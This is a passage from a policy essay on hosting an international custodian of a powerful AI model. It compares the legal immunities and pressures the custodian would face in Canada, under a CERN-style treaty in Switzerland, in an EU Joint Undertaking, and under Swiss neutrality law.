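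2. Canada and the organization negotiate terms, usually in a host-state agreement.
3. Cabinet makes an order under section 5 of the act. If the order includes tax relief, the foreign and finance ministers must recommend it together. Cabinet made one for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in April 2024.
4. The order sets out what the organization gets. Cabinet can give it the legal capacity of a company and the immunities in the UN's own convention, which cover its property, premises, archives and communications. Senior officials can receive the status of diplomats, and other staff can receive immunity for their official work.
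5. If someone disputes the immunity in court, a certificate from the foreign minister counts as proof of the facts, under section 11 of the act.

LawZero fails at the first step because Canada and Germany fund it but are not its members. If the two governments set up a joint body to hold a finished system, that body could qualify, and LawZero could remain a separate research nonprofit.

Cabinet has wide discretion. It "may" make an order, so an organization that meets the definition has no right to one. Each immunity applies only as far as the order states. Canada described this approach as case by case in the Council of Europe's *Comments by States on “Settlement of disputes of a private character”*. The document also summarizes Canadian court rulings on how far particular orders extend.

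Cabinet can also repeal an order without a vote in Parliament, since under Canadian law the power to make a regulation normally includes the power to repeal it. It did so in 1994, in a routine replacement of the order for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Repealing an order would not release Canada from an agreement it had signed. But Canadian judges apply treaties mainly through domestic law, so the custodian might have a good claim before an international tribunal while police were already in its server room. The agreement should therefore require long notice before any repeal takes effect.

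### Two organizations in Montréal

ICAO, the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation, has had its headquarters in Montréal since the 1940s. The Government of Canada's *Headquarters Agreement* (1992) with ICAO would be a good first draft of a custodian's own agreement. ICAO's premises are inviolable, as are its archives, "wherever they may be". Its property is immune from search, requisition and expropriation by officials, judges or legislators, whoever holds it. ICAO may send messages in code. It is also exempt from import and export restrictions on articles it needs for its work, so a custodian with the same clause could argue that Canadian export controls did not bar it from sending a backup copy abroad.

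ICAO has the same immunity from suit as a foreign state, which in Canada does not cover commercial activity. A Canadian citizen in a senior post is protected only for official acts, whereas a foreigner of the same rank has a diplomat's immunity. That difference would matter to a Montréal custodian whose leading scientists were mostly Canadian.

Some of Canada's promises to ICAO may also be hard to enforce in a Canadian court. Canada has agreed that, if public services fail, it will treat ICAO's needs as equal to those of its own essential agencies. Disputes over the agreement go to three arbitrators. Canada's *ICAO Privileges and Immunities Order* (1994) gives effect to the agreement's articles on property, archives, funds and communications, but does not list those on public services or arbitration. A custodian that depends on a steady supply of electricity should ask for the public services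 promise to be included in its own order.

Governments and the Olympic movement created the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999 as a foundation under Swiss law. Its seat is in Lausanne, but it operates from Montréal, where it has more than 130 employees. WADA did not fit Canada's route for intergovernmental organizations. As of October 2024, the Government of Canada's list of orders under the act included ICAO but not WADA.

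Québec took another approach, granting immunities by provincial statute. The Québec Official Publisher's *An Act respecting the immunities granted to the World Anti-Doping Agency* (2018) describes the agency (WADA) as an international non-governmental organization. According to Montréal International, which recruits such bodies to the city, the act protects WADA from civil suits over its anti-doping decisions. This helps if an athlete sues, but criminal procedure is a federal matter, so a federal production order for WADA's files would presumably still be valid.

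WADA therefore answers to authorities in two countries. Swiss authorities supervise the foundation, while Canadian police and courts can reach the staff and files in Montréal. The arrangement makes it easier for WADA to leave Canada, since it could move its offices without dissolving itself, and its partners have used this as leverage. European governments pressed for a move because they thought athletes' data lacked proper protection in Montréal, according to Reuters' *Canada will act to keep doping agency WADA in Montreal* (2015). That year Canada brought the agency's international handling of personal data under its federal privacy law. In 2017 WADA's board accepted a joint offer from Québec and Ottawa to stay until 2031.

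ICAO had leverage of the same kind in 2013, when Qatar offered to host it. Aviation Week's *ICAO commits to Montreal through 2036* reports that the organization signed a new agreement with Canada instead. A host that wants to keep an institution will listen to its complaints, but Canada would have less reason to listen if the institution held a system that Ottawa would never let out of the country.

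### Pressure that Washington has applied

Pressure from the United States has quickly changed Canadian digital policy before. On Friday 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks because Canada was about to collect a tax on large technology companies, most of them American. By Sunday night Canada had agreed to drop the tax, and the talks resumed. Parliament had passed the tax a year earlier, and the government had defended it until that weekend.

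Defence supply has given Washington similar influence. In April 1999 the State Department ended most of Canada's exemption from American arms-export licences because it feared that technology was leaking to other countries. Canadian defence firms depended on the exemption, so Ottawa wrote the controlled-goods rules into its Defence Production Act, and in 2001 the Americans restored much of the exemption. Those rules, which might determine which foreigners may work on a custodian's AI, therefore exist largely because of American pressure.

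An emergency can put even a close ally's supplies at risk. In April 2020 the White House used the Defense Production Act to demand masks from 3M, and the company said that officials had also asked it to stop exporting them to Canada. Canada protested, and within days 3M and the White House reached a deal that let the exports continue.

Extradition works through the courts, but it can draw a host into another country's dispute. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, in Vancouver at the request of the United States. Days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them for more than 1,000 days. President Trump said he might intervene in Meng's case if it would help him get a trade deal with China. A custodian's engineers in Montréal could also face extradition if American prosecutors accused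 them of something that was a crime in Canada too.

The United States can also act without going through the Canadian government. In January 2025 the World Anti-Doping Agency confirmed that the United States had not paid its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million, after a dispute over how the agency had handled positive tests by Chinese swimmers. Canadian nationality does not protect a person from American sanctions either. A sanctioned Canadian judge of the International Criminal Court lost the use of payment cards issued in Canada.

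Canada sometimes refuses to go along with the United States. It stayed out of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and it has long forbidden Canadian companies to obey the American embargo on Cuba. It seems to resist best when the dispute touches its sovereignty and the harm to its trade is modest. A dispute over a powerful AI would certainly involve sovereignty, but the harm to trade could be very great.

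### What people fear

No public record shows the United States asking Canada to seize an AI, weaken its safeguards or cut off its foreign users. The fear that it might is reasonable, and is based on the cases above and the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But these cases are evidence of American leverage in general, and demanding an institution's model weights would be a much bigger step than demanding that Canada drop a tax.

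Canada's membership in the Five Eyes, through which it shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, is another concern. Canada relies heavily on American intelligence, so a threat to withhold it would be serious. Press reports in February 2025 claimed that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, wanted to expel Canada from the group, but Navarro denied it. The alliance has already come up in a milder way in the debate over C-22. Anandasangaree's spokesman defended the bill by pointing out that Canada is the only Five Eyes member without a lawful-access law, The Korea Times reports. This comparison doesn't show that any ally asked for the bill.

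In March 2022, Canada and the United States announced negotiations on an agreement under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which would let each country's authorities send orders for data straight to providers in the other. They had not concluded an agreement by the middle of 2025, and people sometimes exaggerate what the talks could lead to. At present, American police who want records from a purely Canadian organization normally ask the Canadian government, which then seeks an order from a Canadian judge. C-22 contains provisions on cross-border production of data, and critics of the earlier bill suspected that similar provisions were meant to prepare for a deal.

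A CLOUD Act agreement between Canada and the United States would cover only investigations of serious crime. Britain's agreement applies to communications and other data that providers hold for their users, so a similar Canadian one would probably cover questions put to the custodian but not the AI's weights. The custodian would lose the protection of the Canadian official and the Canadian judge who now review American investigators' requests. If it rented machines from an American cloud company, it might not have that protection even now, because the CLOUD Act also lets American courts demand data that the company controls abroad.

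### Whether a middle power is more trusted

Supporters of a Canadian seat argue that other countries would trust it more than an American one because Canada has no ambition to dominate them. ICAO is the best evidence for this. Nearly every country belongs to it, including China and Russia, and a Chinese official, Fang Liu, ran it from Montréal between 2015 and 2021. She was in office for most of the Meng dispute, when relations between Canada and China were at their worst in decades.

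However, ICAO publishes most of what it produces, so a member state risks little by having its files in Montréal. A country that sent a custodian questions about its own vaccines or reactors would risk far more. Canada's general standing is also weaker than Canadians tend to assume. It lost its bids for a temporary seat on the UN Security Council in 2010 and 2020, the second time to Norway and Ireland. Countries cast these votes for many reasons, but the results don't suggest unusual trust in Canada.

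Canada's alliances are a more specific problem. Canada belongs to NATO and runs the air defence of North America jointly with the United States. Under the Emergencies Act, cabinet can declare a war emergency over an armed conflict that involves "Canada or any of its allies", and may then issue almost any order it reasonably thinks necessary. A war between the United States and China could therefore give Ottawa legal grounds to requisition a custodian's computers even if nobody had attacked Canada. An agreement like ICAO's would forbid this, but to honour it Ottawa would have to put its promise to the custodian ahead of an ally at war.

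German or Japanese scientists might accept that risk, since their countries are also American allies and Canada would probably give them steadier access than the United States would. Chinese scientists have much less reason to distinguish between a custodian in Montréal and one in Virginia. Indian and Brazilian scientists, whose countries are aligned with neither the United States nor China, would probably care first about who can read the query records, and only then about which country hosts the custodian.

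## How treaty status shields an institution: CERN's immunities

CERN has relied since 1955 on a treaty with Switzerland, where courts apply treaties directly. In Canada, by contrast, the cabinet can repeal the order that grants an organization its immunities. Chatham House argues that CERN's treaty status, immunities and direct government funding protect it from political pressure better than even national laboratories are protected. CERN's founding texts support much of this argument, but they also contain a security clause that a host government could use against a custodian.

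### How CERN got its protection

The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal for a European laboratory in December 1949, according to CERN's *Origins*. In February 1952 European governments agreed to set up a provisional council to plan it, and that October the council chose Geneva over sites in Denmark, France and the Netherlands. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to the city's central position, Switzerland's neutrality during the war and the international organizations already based there.

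Some Genevans thought a nuclear laboratory would endanger Swiss neutrality. The communist Swiss Workers' Party collected 7,634 signatures for a ban. Genève internationale's *Chapter 14*, part of a history of the city's international buildings, also records that William Rappard, who had helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva, questioned whether Hitler's Germany would have respected Swiss territory with such an institute on it. Voters rejected the ban by more than two to one in June 1953. Switzerland signed the founding convention the next month, after being assured that the research would be strictly scientific and that CERN would publish all its results.

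CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives the laboratory legal personality in its member states but very little immunity. It leaves privileges, "if any", to separate agreements with each state. Switzerland signed its agreement in June 1955. France signed one in September 1965, when CERN needed land on the French side of the border, and revised it in 1972.

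CERN's other member states took much longer than its hosts to grant it international status. CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004) reports that CERN had this status only in its two host states until the new protocol offered similar protection in every country that joined it. The protocol's main practical purpose was to spare CERN taxes, customs duties and visa problems as equipment and staff moved around Europe, but it also protects CERN's property and documents in the countries that joined.

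### An order for the weights

Suppose a custodian near Geneva has agreements worded exactly like CERN's, and the Swiss authorities want a copy of its model weights. The most important text is the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955).

If a prosecutor orders the custodian to hand over the AI's weights, the custodian can refuse, and no Swiss judge can fine it for doing so. Article 6 gives the organization immunity from every form of legal action unless its council, or someone the council has authorized, formally waives it.

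The police then go to the data centre. Under Article 3, no Swiss official may enter without the express consent of the director-general or an authorized representative. The 2004 protocol, printed in English in the Dutch official gazette (Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Protocol inzake de voorrechten en immuniteiten van de Europese Organisatie voor Kernfysisch*, 2004), allows officials to presume consent in a disaster, which might include a fire, if there is no time to ask. A custodian could accept such a clause for firefighters and add that nobody who enters under it may copy or remove a drive.

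Officials might look instead for a backup that a private firm stores elsewhere in Switzerland. Article 6 also covers this backup, because it protects the organization's property from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. Article 4 makes archives and documents inviolable, but nobody had model weights in mind in 1955, and a government lawyer might argue that a file that runs as a machine is not a document. The custodian could reply that the file is at least property. The 2004 protocol is safer because it covers documents "in whatever form", but a new agreement should name the weights explicitly.

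The Swiss agreement doesn't protect a backup kept in another country, because the words "wherever they are" bind only Swiss officials. The custodian would need a promise of protection from each country where it keeps a copy. CERN has such promises from the states that joined the 2004 protocol.

The staff could be targeted next, but they have immunity for what they do in their official role. A Swiss court could not, for example, punish an engineer for keeping a password secret on the director-general's instructions. CERN's convention also forbids staff to take instructions from any government. But the immunity exists to protect the organization, so the director-general must lift it when it obstructs justice and lifting it would not harm the organization.

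Swiss engineers are also a vulnerability because they can be called up for military service. Article 18 of the 1955 agreement exempts only those on a short list that CERN and the government agree on. In a mobilization, the director-general can ask for other Swiss staff to be called up later, but the government may refuse. Under the same terms, the government could call up a Swiss engineer who knew how to access the AI's weights and place that engineer under military orders.

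Many people who work at CERN are not its employees. In *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, Favre, a member of CERN's legal service, counts about 3,200 employed staff and about 13,000 associated staff. Most of the associated staff are scientists and engineers who belong to a university or institute at home. Whatever immunity they have at CERN, their careers depend on employers that must obey national law. A custodian that let visiting scientists handle its weights would give their governments a way to reach the weights through those employers.

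A host government could also put pressure on the custodian through its contractors. CERN's legal texts include an agreement with France and Switzerland on which law applies to certain contractors on its site. A firm that cools the custodian's machines would likewise answer to ordinary courts for its own conduct. The 1955 agreement also has no equivalent of Canada's promise to ICAO on public services. If the government told the power company to disconnect a custodian with similar terms, the custodian could argue that this was a forbidden form of interference, but its computers would be off in the meantime.

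None of these steps gives the authorities a lawful right to the weights, but two others might. One is to ask the custodian's council for a waiver. CERN's convention sets no special majority for waivers, so the ordinary rule seems to apply, which requires more than half of all member states to attend and a simple majority of those attending and voting to approve. Under that rule, a council of twenty could meet with eleven states present and approve a waiver with six votes. Requiring unanimity would be safer, although a single state could then block a waiver that a criminal investigation needed.

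The other is Article 26, which says that nothing in the agreement affects the right of the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, to take all useful precautions for the country's security. The cabinet only has to contact the organization as quickly as circumstances allow, so that the two can agree on how to protect the organization's interests. The custodian would argue that a precaution means something like a police cordon, and that copying the weights is an acquisition. This is probably the better reading, because otherwise the cabinet could set aside every other article whenever it liked. But the cabinet decides first. A dispute goes to a tribunal of three, and the agreement does not require the government to wait for the tribunal's ruling before copying the weights.

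The 2004 protocol reserves a similar right for every state that joins it, which suggests that governments will insist on a clause like this. A custodian could still negotiate limits on it. For instance, the host might be allowed to disconnect the system from the network in an emergency, but never to copy, alter or remove the weights.

A government willing to wait could also end the agreement by giving two years' notice if talks on revising it fail. Two years is ample time to move a set of files and may be enough to find another data centre. But leaving might not be simple, because Article 7 exempts only CERN's publications from import and export bans. ICAO's broader exemption in Canada would suit a custodian much better.

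### Rules of its own

Immunity also lets CERN write many of the rules that a parliament would normally write for it. It sets its own rules on staff, finance and safety, and has its own health insurance and pension fund. CERN states that it is not subject to any national jurisdiction and that it processes personal data solely under its internal rules, which draw on European principles. It cites the European Data Protection Board, which accepts that the EU's data protection regulation does not affect the immunities of international organizations.

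A custodian with the same status could decide for itself how long to keep query records. A law like Canada's lawful-access bill could not make it store metadata for the police. But a biologist who thought the custodian had leaked her questions to a rival could not complain to a national regulator. She would have to use the custodian's internal procedure and, if that failed, arbitration.

### The black-hole lawsuits

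In 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around that would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. A few people feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes, which would grow and swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), an article by the law professor Eric Johnson, describes the lawsuits that resulted. CERN's safety assessors saw "no conceivable danger", and the collider has since run for years without harm. The lawsuits are useful for thinking about a custodian because the plaintiffs alleged the worst harm imaginable and no court ruled on whether they were right.

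A Swiss court dismissed one action because of CERN's immunity. In Germany, a plaintiff instead sued the federal government, seeking to make it use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. The suit had failed by early 2009, though an appeal to the constitutional court was pending. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a brief email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, two plaintiffs sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped fund the collider, for failing to publish an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but held that the American role was too small for the law requiring such statements to apply.

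CERN's agreements require it to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. As far as Johnson could tell, none of the plaintiffs had tried this. He thought it might well be pointless, since CERN controls the form of the arbitration.

Johnson argued that an American court was more promising, because CERN's immunities did not extend to the United States. A plaintiff would only have to show that the court had authority over a European defendant, which under the US Constitution requires "minimum contacts" with the state where the court sits. CERN had created such contacts by spreading the work of handling the collider's data over a worldwide computing grid, after realizing in 1999 that it could not afford enough computers itself. American sites were to handle a quarter of the data, half of that at Fermilab, a government laboratory in Illinois. A federal court in Virginia had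 once held that using a computer network in the state was enough, so Johnson considered the case for jurisdiction in Illinois clear-cut.

A custodian that rented machines in Illinois would run the same risk. An American judge could not send marshals into its headquarters near Geneva, but could order the firm that owned the machines to switch them off. The host agreements also do not bind foreign governments, which could impose sanctions, as the United States has on the International Criminal Court.

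A custodian could also seek immunity in the United States. Under the *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945), an organization qualifies if the United States takes part in it and the President designates it by executive order. President Bush gave this status to ITER, the international fusion project in France, in *Executive Order 13451* (2007). A custodian would have to accept American participation, probably with a vote, and the President could withdraw the protection. Congress can also pass a law for a particular organization, so Johnson's conclusion about CERN holds only while U.S. law remains as it was in 2009.

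It is unclear whether a judge would have stopped the collider. American courts seldom forbid something merely because it is risky, but Johnson found that they can. In one case, a railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because a landslide might hit a passing train. A federal appeals court ruled for the railway in 1946, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", even though the judges accepted that a disaster was unlikely.

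A judge in the black-hole case would have faced calculations that few people can follow, and might have had to hear the request for an injunction within ten days. Expert witnesses would have helped less than usual, because the collider's defenders had careers that depended on it and its opponents thought their lives were in danger. Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine how an institution reached its conclusion: whether its theory could be defective, its calculations careless, or its reviewers credulous or biased. He mentions artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might bring such a case to court. A judge could apply his method to a custodian without understanding its model, for example by asking whether the people who set the guardrail's threshold α depended on fees from users who wanted it looser.

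### Who restrains an immune custodian

With CERN's immunities, a custodian would never have to answer that question in a Swiss court. Suppose its staff set α far too high and a user obtained a workable design for a pathogen. People in Geneva who learned of the danger beforehand could not get an injunction. People who fell ill afterwards would have to rely on whatever procedure the custodian had set up for claims against itself. The 1955 agreement also provides that Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what CERN does. A foreign country whose citizens had died would not be bound by that clause, but it would face a long legal argument.

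Supporters of immunity reply that CERN is still subject to oversight. Its council can waive its immunity in a particular case. Member states appoint the director-general, can dismiss him or her by a two-thirds vote, and approve the programme and budget every year. The council also has committees for science, finance and audit, and uses external auditors. The 2004 protocol requires CERN to settle private disputes in a way that is fair, impartial and binding. CERN also has an agreement with France and Switzerland on radiation protection and the safety of its facilities.

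These controls are real, but several would be weaker for a custodian because its member states would be among its most important users. If most of them wanted the AI to answer questions about pathogens more freely, the committees probably wouldn't stop them, and the German lawsuit suggests that it is hard for citizens to dictate how their own government votes. Member states can also use their control for political ends that have little to do with safety. CERN's council, for example, ended the laboratory's cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

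The radiation agreement is a better starting point, since it involves the host governments in safety without subjecting CERN to their courts. A custodian's treaty could go further and create an independent panel that could suspend the system and would have to publish its reasons. The panel would need access to the guardrail and the query records, but not a copy of the weights. Governments might try to influence the panel too, which is an argument for letting it stop the system but not change it.

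Immunity has exceptions, and some of them help people with a grievance, though none of those described here would have stopped the collider. The 2004 protocol protects only CERN's "official activities" and lets people sue over accidents involving its vehicles, enforce arbitration awards against it, and bring a counterclaim if CERN sues them first. After *Jam*, American courts can also hear many suits over commercial activity, as Canadian courts can against ICAO.

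### Open physics and a secret AI

CERN has kept its immunities for seventy years, but governments have rarely had a reason to break them. Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available, so governments can learn what it has found without breaching its immunities.

This openness was a condition of Switzerland's consent in 1953, amid fears that nuclear research on Swiss soil would serve one side in the Cold War. The historian Speich Chassé links the choice of Geneva to a wider debate about the neutrality of science and about who would use its discoveries, and for what. Publication answered both worries because no country could gain a secret by hosting the laboratory or had to trust the others to share results.

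A custodian can't follow CERN's practice of publishing its work, because if it published its model's weights, it would have nothing left to guard. It could copy the ban on military work but would struggle to enforce it, since the same answer from the AI could help make a vaccine or a weapon. Its members would have to trust one another about things they could not see, and the host would know that something extremely valuable was on premises its police had promised not to enter. CERN's record therefore provides little evidence of how a government would behave if the temptation were great, and Article 26 in particular has never been tested under those conditions.

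The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna is a closer parallel to a custodian than CERN in one respect, because it keeps secrets. Its inspectors learn confidential details of countries' nuclear plants, and its statute forbids staff to disclose them. Austria has still granted it immunities, so governments do sometimes accept a treaty body of this kind. But the agency holds information about other people's facilities, whereas a custodian would hold a working system that anyone with the files and enough computers could run.

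A custodian could still publish its access rules, its values of α and its safety tests, and let member states inspect the rest on site. This would give outsiders grounds to trust it without making the weights easier to copy, although people trying to get around the guardrail would also read the published tests.

### The faster European alternative

The best-known plan for a European "CERN for AI" does not use CERN's legal form. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (formerly the International Centre for Future Generations), proposes an institution that would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues asked The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare six existing institutions, including CERN, Euratom and the Belgian chip research centre Imec. The analysis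 favoured a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union for research partnerships between governments and companies.

Speed was a large part of the reason. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for Europe, was operating ten months after it was formally proposed, whereas CERN's convention took effect almost five years after de Broglie proposed the laboratory. A Joint Undertaking can also take money from companies as well as governments, include countries outside the EU, develop commercial products, share profits among its members and pay salaries that compete with those of private laboratories. The seven legal requirements that Petropoulos and colleagues set out for the institution do not include immunity from governments.

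The comparison of speeds somewhat understates how quickly a treaty organization can start work. Governments met in Paris in December 1951 to discuss CERN's laboratory. A provisional council was in place about two months later, in early 1952, and chose the site later that year. A custodian could likewise begin under a short interim agreement while diplomats negotiated the full treaty. However, it would be unwise to bring the weights to the site before the host had signed its part, because they could be seized. CERN's interim council did not face this risk because it had no accelerator yet.

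A Joint Undertaking would normally share the EU's own privileges, which would give it some protection from its host. Its premises and archives would be inviolable, so German or Spanish police could not enter at will, and national authorities would need permission from the EU's Court of Justice to seize its property. But the privileges would not protect it from the EU itself. EU ministers create a Joint Undertaking by regulation, on a proposal from the European Commission, and they can rewrite or repeal the regulation by the same procedure. Canada and Britain, which would ideally be founding members under the plan, would have no vote on such changes. The privileges would bind governments outside the EU only if those governments agreed to them separately.

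This matters less for the institution Petropoulos and colleagues propose than it would for a neutral custodian. They want a publicly controlled institution that advances European goals. They also expect it to license its closed models to trusted companies, which would run them for customers, so copies of the weights would leave the protected premises in any case.

A Joint Undertaking has one clear advantage over CERN's legal form, which is that it has no general immunity from suit, and people it harms can claim damages in the EU's Court of Justice. The plaintiffs in the black-hole case never found a court with that authority over CERN.

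## What Swiss neutrality obliges the host to do

Swiss neutrality helped bring CERN to Geneva, and it is still the main argument for putting an AI custodian in Switzerland. It restricts what the Swiss government may do for a country at war, but the duties are narrower than many people assume, and most of them apply only once two states are fighting.

### The law and the policy

The Swiss foreign ministry (the FDFA) distinguishes between the law of neutrality and the policy of neutrality. The law, as the FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026) explains, comes from the Hague Conventions of 1907 and is now part of customary international law. Other states must respect the neutral country's territory. In return, the neutral country must:

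- stay out of wars between other states;
- give the warring parties no military support, such as weapons from its army's stocks;
- keep them from using its territory;
- treat them equally if it limits private exports of military equipment.

The policy is everything else the government does to make its neutrality credible, and the government adjusts it as circumstances change. The Swiss constitution has required the authorities to safeguard neutrality since 1848, but it leaves room for these adjustments because it treats neutrality as a means to an end, not as a purpose of the state.

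The law of neutrality covers only wars between states. It doesn't apply to civil wars or to military operations that the UN Security Council has authorized. Neither a trade war over chips nor most hacking would trigger it. The United States and China could therefore put great pressure on a custodian for years without Switzerland having any legal duty to treat them alike.

A permanently neutral country does have one important duty in peacetime, which is to avoid military commitments that would stop it from being neutral later. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021), an ETH Zürich study, applies this to agreements on sharing intelligence about cyber threats and suggests a clause that suspends the sharing if it endangers neutrality. A Swiss state institute that promised NATO regular access to its AI would need a similar clause.

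### Helping one side in a war

Suppose the United States and China go to war at sea while a custodian near Geneva serves scientists in both countries. An American naval laboratory asks the custodian how sound travels through a particular layer of seawater. An answer would help the laboratory find submarines. Whether the custodian may give one depends partly on who runs it.

If the custodian is a Swiss government institute, it is probably not allowed to help a military that is at war. A neutral state must not support either side's military, so in a war involving China, offering China the same help as its opponent would not make the support lawful. The rule is clear for ammunition, but much less clear for a scientific answer that might also be useful to whale researchers.

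A private custodian has more freedom. Under the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), a neutral state need not stop private exports of arms or of "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet". If it restricts them, Article 9 requires it to apply the restriction to both sides. The *Faktenblatt* (2026), the foreign ministry's (EDA) fact sheet on arms exports, adds that this requirement covers only material relevant to the particular war. In a purely naval war, for example, Switzerland could let one side buy equipment for ground troops. By the same test, the question about seawater is relevant to the war and a question about wheat disease probably isn't.

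It is harder to say whether a private custodian could decide on its own to answer the Americans and refuse the Chinese. The convention lets an arms maker sell to one side only, but Article 9 requires the neutral state to make sure that telegraph and telephone companies apply any limits they set to both sides. A custodian exchanges messages with its users, as a telegraph company does, but it also composes the replies, which makes it more like an arms maker or a consulting engineer. Still, the Swiss government could make a respectable case from the telegraph rule for forcing the custodian to treat both sides equally.

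Governments have done little to settle such questions. Cordey and Kohler reviewed the views that 23 states had published on international law in cyberspace. Only six states had explicitly accepted that neutrality law applies there, and none had explained in detail how. Nasu (2020) observes that this body of law has stagnated while the ways of transmitting knowledge and services have multiplied. States disagree even about how the telegraph rule applies to the internet. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, records the French view that a warring state may send data through a neutral country's networks if this does not affect the neutral country.

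Some lawyers would hold the host to a stricter standard. Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, argues that neutrality law can cover even private firms that share intelligence on cyber defence. On this view, a custodian that helped one side find flaws in its military software might put Switzerland in breach. Tang also argues that every state that stays out of a war has these duties, whether or not it calls itself neutral, though other scholars consider neutrality optional. If Tang is right, Canada would have much the same duties as Switzerland in a war neither had joined. The many governments that armed Ukraine have not acted as if they had these duties.

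The host's own involvement also matters. *Operation Rubicon* studies Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher company that the CIA secretly part-owned. It concludes that Switzerland would have broken neutrality law if the company had supplied rigged machines to Yugoslavia during the 1999 war or to Iraq during the 2003 war.

A custodian established by treaty would not be a party to the Hague Conventions, and Switzerland could disclaim responsibility for its actions, as it does in its agreement with CERN. But Switzerland would still have to keep warring states from using its territory. The 1907 convention forbids them to set up equipment there for communicating with their forces, and forbids the neutral state to allow it. If the United States were at war with China and the American military had its own terminals in the custodian's building, Switzerland might have to remove them, and China would blame it if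 it didn't. But Switzerland would have agreed that its police could not enter the building without the director-general's consent.

In that situation the Swiss cabinet would have a plausible reason to invoke a security clause like Article 26 of CERN's agreement. Neutrality, which was supposed to protect the premises, could become a ground for entering them. A host-state agreement could reduce this danger by requiring the custodian to suspend all military use when a war begins and by letting member states outside the war check that it has done so.

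The simplest rule for any of these custodians would be to refuse questions relevant to the war from every country fighting in it. This would satisfy the duty of equal treatment, but the effects would be unequal if only one country had powerful models of its own. The guardrail would also have to detect military questions disguised as civilian ones.

Neutrality law also restricts what warring states may do to the host. According to the FDFA's *Switzerland's position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2021), these states may not take control of a neutral country's computers to carry out cyber operations, and in principle they may not damage its data networks. Using the custodian's machines to attack an enemy would therefore violate Swiss neutrality, but copying the AI's weights might not, since Cordey and Kohler list cyber espionage among the questions that remain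 open.

### Sanctions after 2022

Switzerland's response to the invasion of Ukraine shows how much its policy can change without a change in the law. After hesitating briefly in February 2022, the government adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. The government considers this compatible with neutrality because the law restricts military support, not economic measures. Switzerland therefore sanctions Russia but not Ukraine, and refuses weapons to both.

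The Embargo Act of 2002 lets the Swiss government enforce sanctions imposed by the UN, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by Switzerland's main trading partners. The UN's sanctions are binding, but the government can choose whether to adopt the others. A private custodian in Switzerland would have to obey any it adopted. Switzerland's sanctions against Russia include limits on technology exports and on IT consulting for Russian companies, so some Russian users could lose access to the AI without any decision by the UN.

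Opponents of this policy collected enough signatures to force a vote on stricter neutrality. The Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* describes their proposed constitutional amendment, which would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on warring states, apart from UN sanctions and measures to stop people from evading sanctions. It would also have barred Switzerland from cooperating with a military alliance unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be attacked. On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected the proposal.

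A stricter rule would have helped a custodian by leaving Switzerland almost no power to use sanctions to cut off Chinese, Russian or American scientists during a war, since each of those countries can veto UN sanctions against itself. But it might also have made the custodian less secure, because a small country depends on foreign partners for warnings about hackers, and many of Switzerland's natural partners are in NATO.

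### Ammunition for Ukraine and arms for America

Switzerland has been stricter about weapons than about sanctions. Germany asked twice in 2022 for permission to send Ukraine 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition that it had bought decades earlier. Switzerland refused both times and turned down similar requests from Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands. Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe* reports that the Dutch then stopped buying Swiss weapons and that Germany excluded Swiss manufacturers from a large order.

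After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Switzerland stopped issuing new licences for arms exports to the United States. Existing licences remained valid because the government found they had no relevance to the war. A group of officials would keep reviewing these exports, along with goods with both civilian and military uses. The defence minister, Martin Pfister, said the government did not fear a backlash, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US*. Switzerland also refused two American requests for war-related flights over its territory.

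A custodian's services could come under the same kind of review. Evelyne Schmid, an expert in international law at the University of Lausanne, pointed out that Swiss authorities can suspend or revoke arms licences already granted. If Switzerland applied similar controls to an AI's answers, foreign users could lose access partway through a project.

Parliament voted in December 2025 to relax the arms export rules, but left-wing parties and campaign groups forced a referendum. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 per cent of voters approved the change. The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules* explains that Switzerland may now allow exports to 36 partner countries, including the United States, even while they are at war, if the equipment gives them no military advantage. Buyers will also find it easier to pass Swiss weapons on to other countries. But Fakti's *Switzerland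 approves freer arms exports* reports that Switzerland still may not supply Ukraine, directly or indirectly, because the duty of equal treatment still applies.

### Whether neutrality has weakened

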